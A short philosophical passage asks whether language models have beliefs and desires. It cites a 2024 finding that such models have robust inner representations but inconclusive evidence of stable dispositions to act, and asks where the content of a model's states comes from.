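Language models are a harder case. Goldstein and Levinstein concluded in 2024 that these models have robust inner representations, but found the evidence inconclusive on whether the models are disposed to act in the stable ways that beliefs and desires require. More evidence about action could settle whether a model meets Tye's condition, but not, by itself, whether the content of a given state came from the world, the text or the people who approved its answers.
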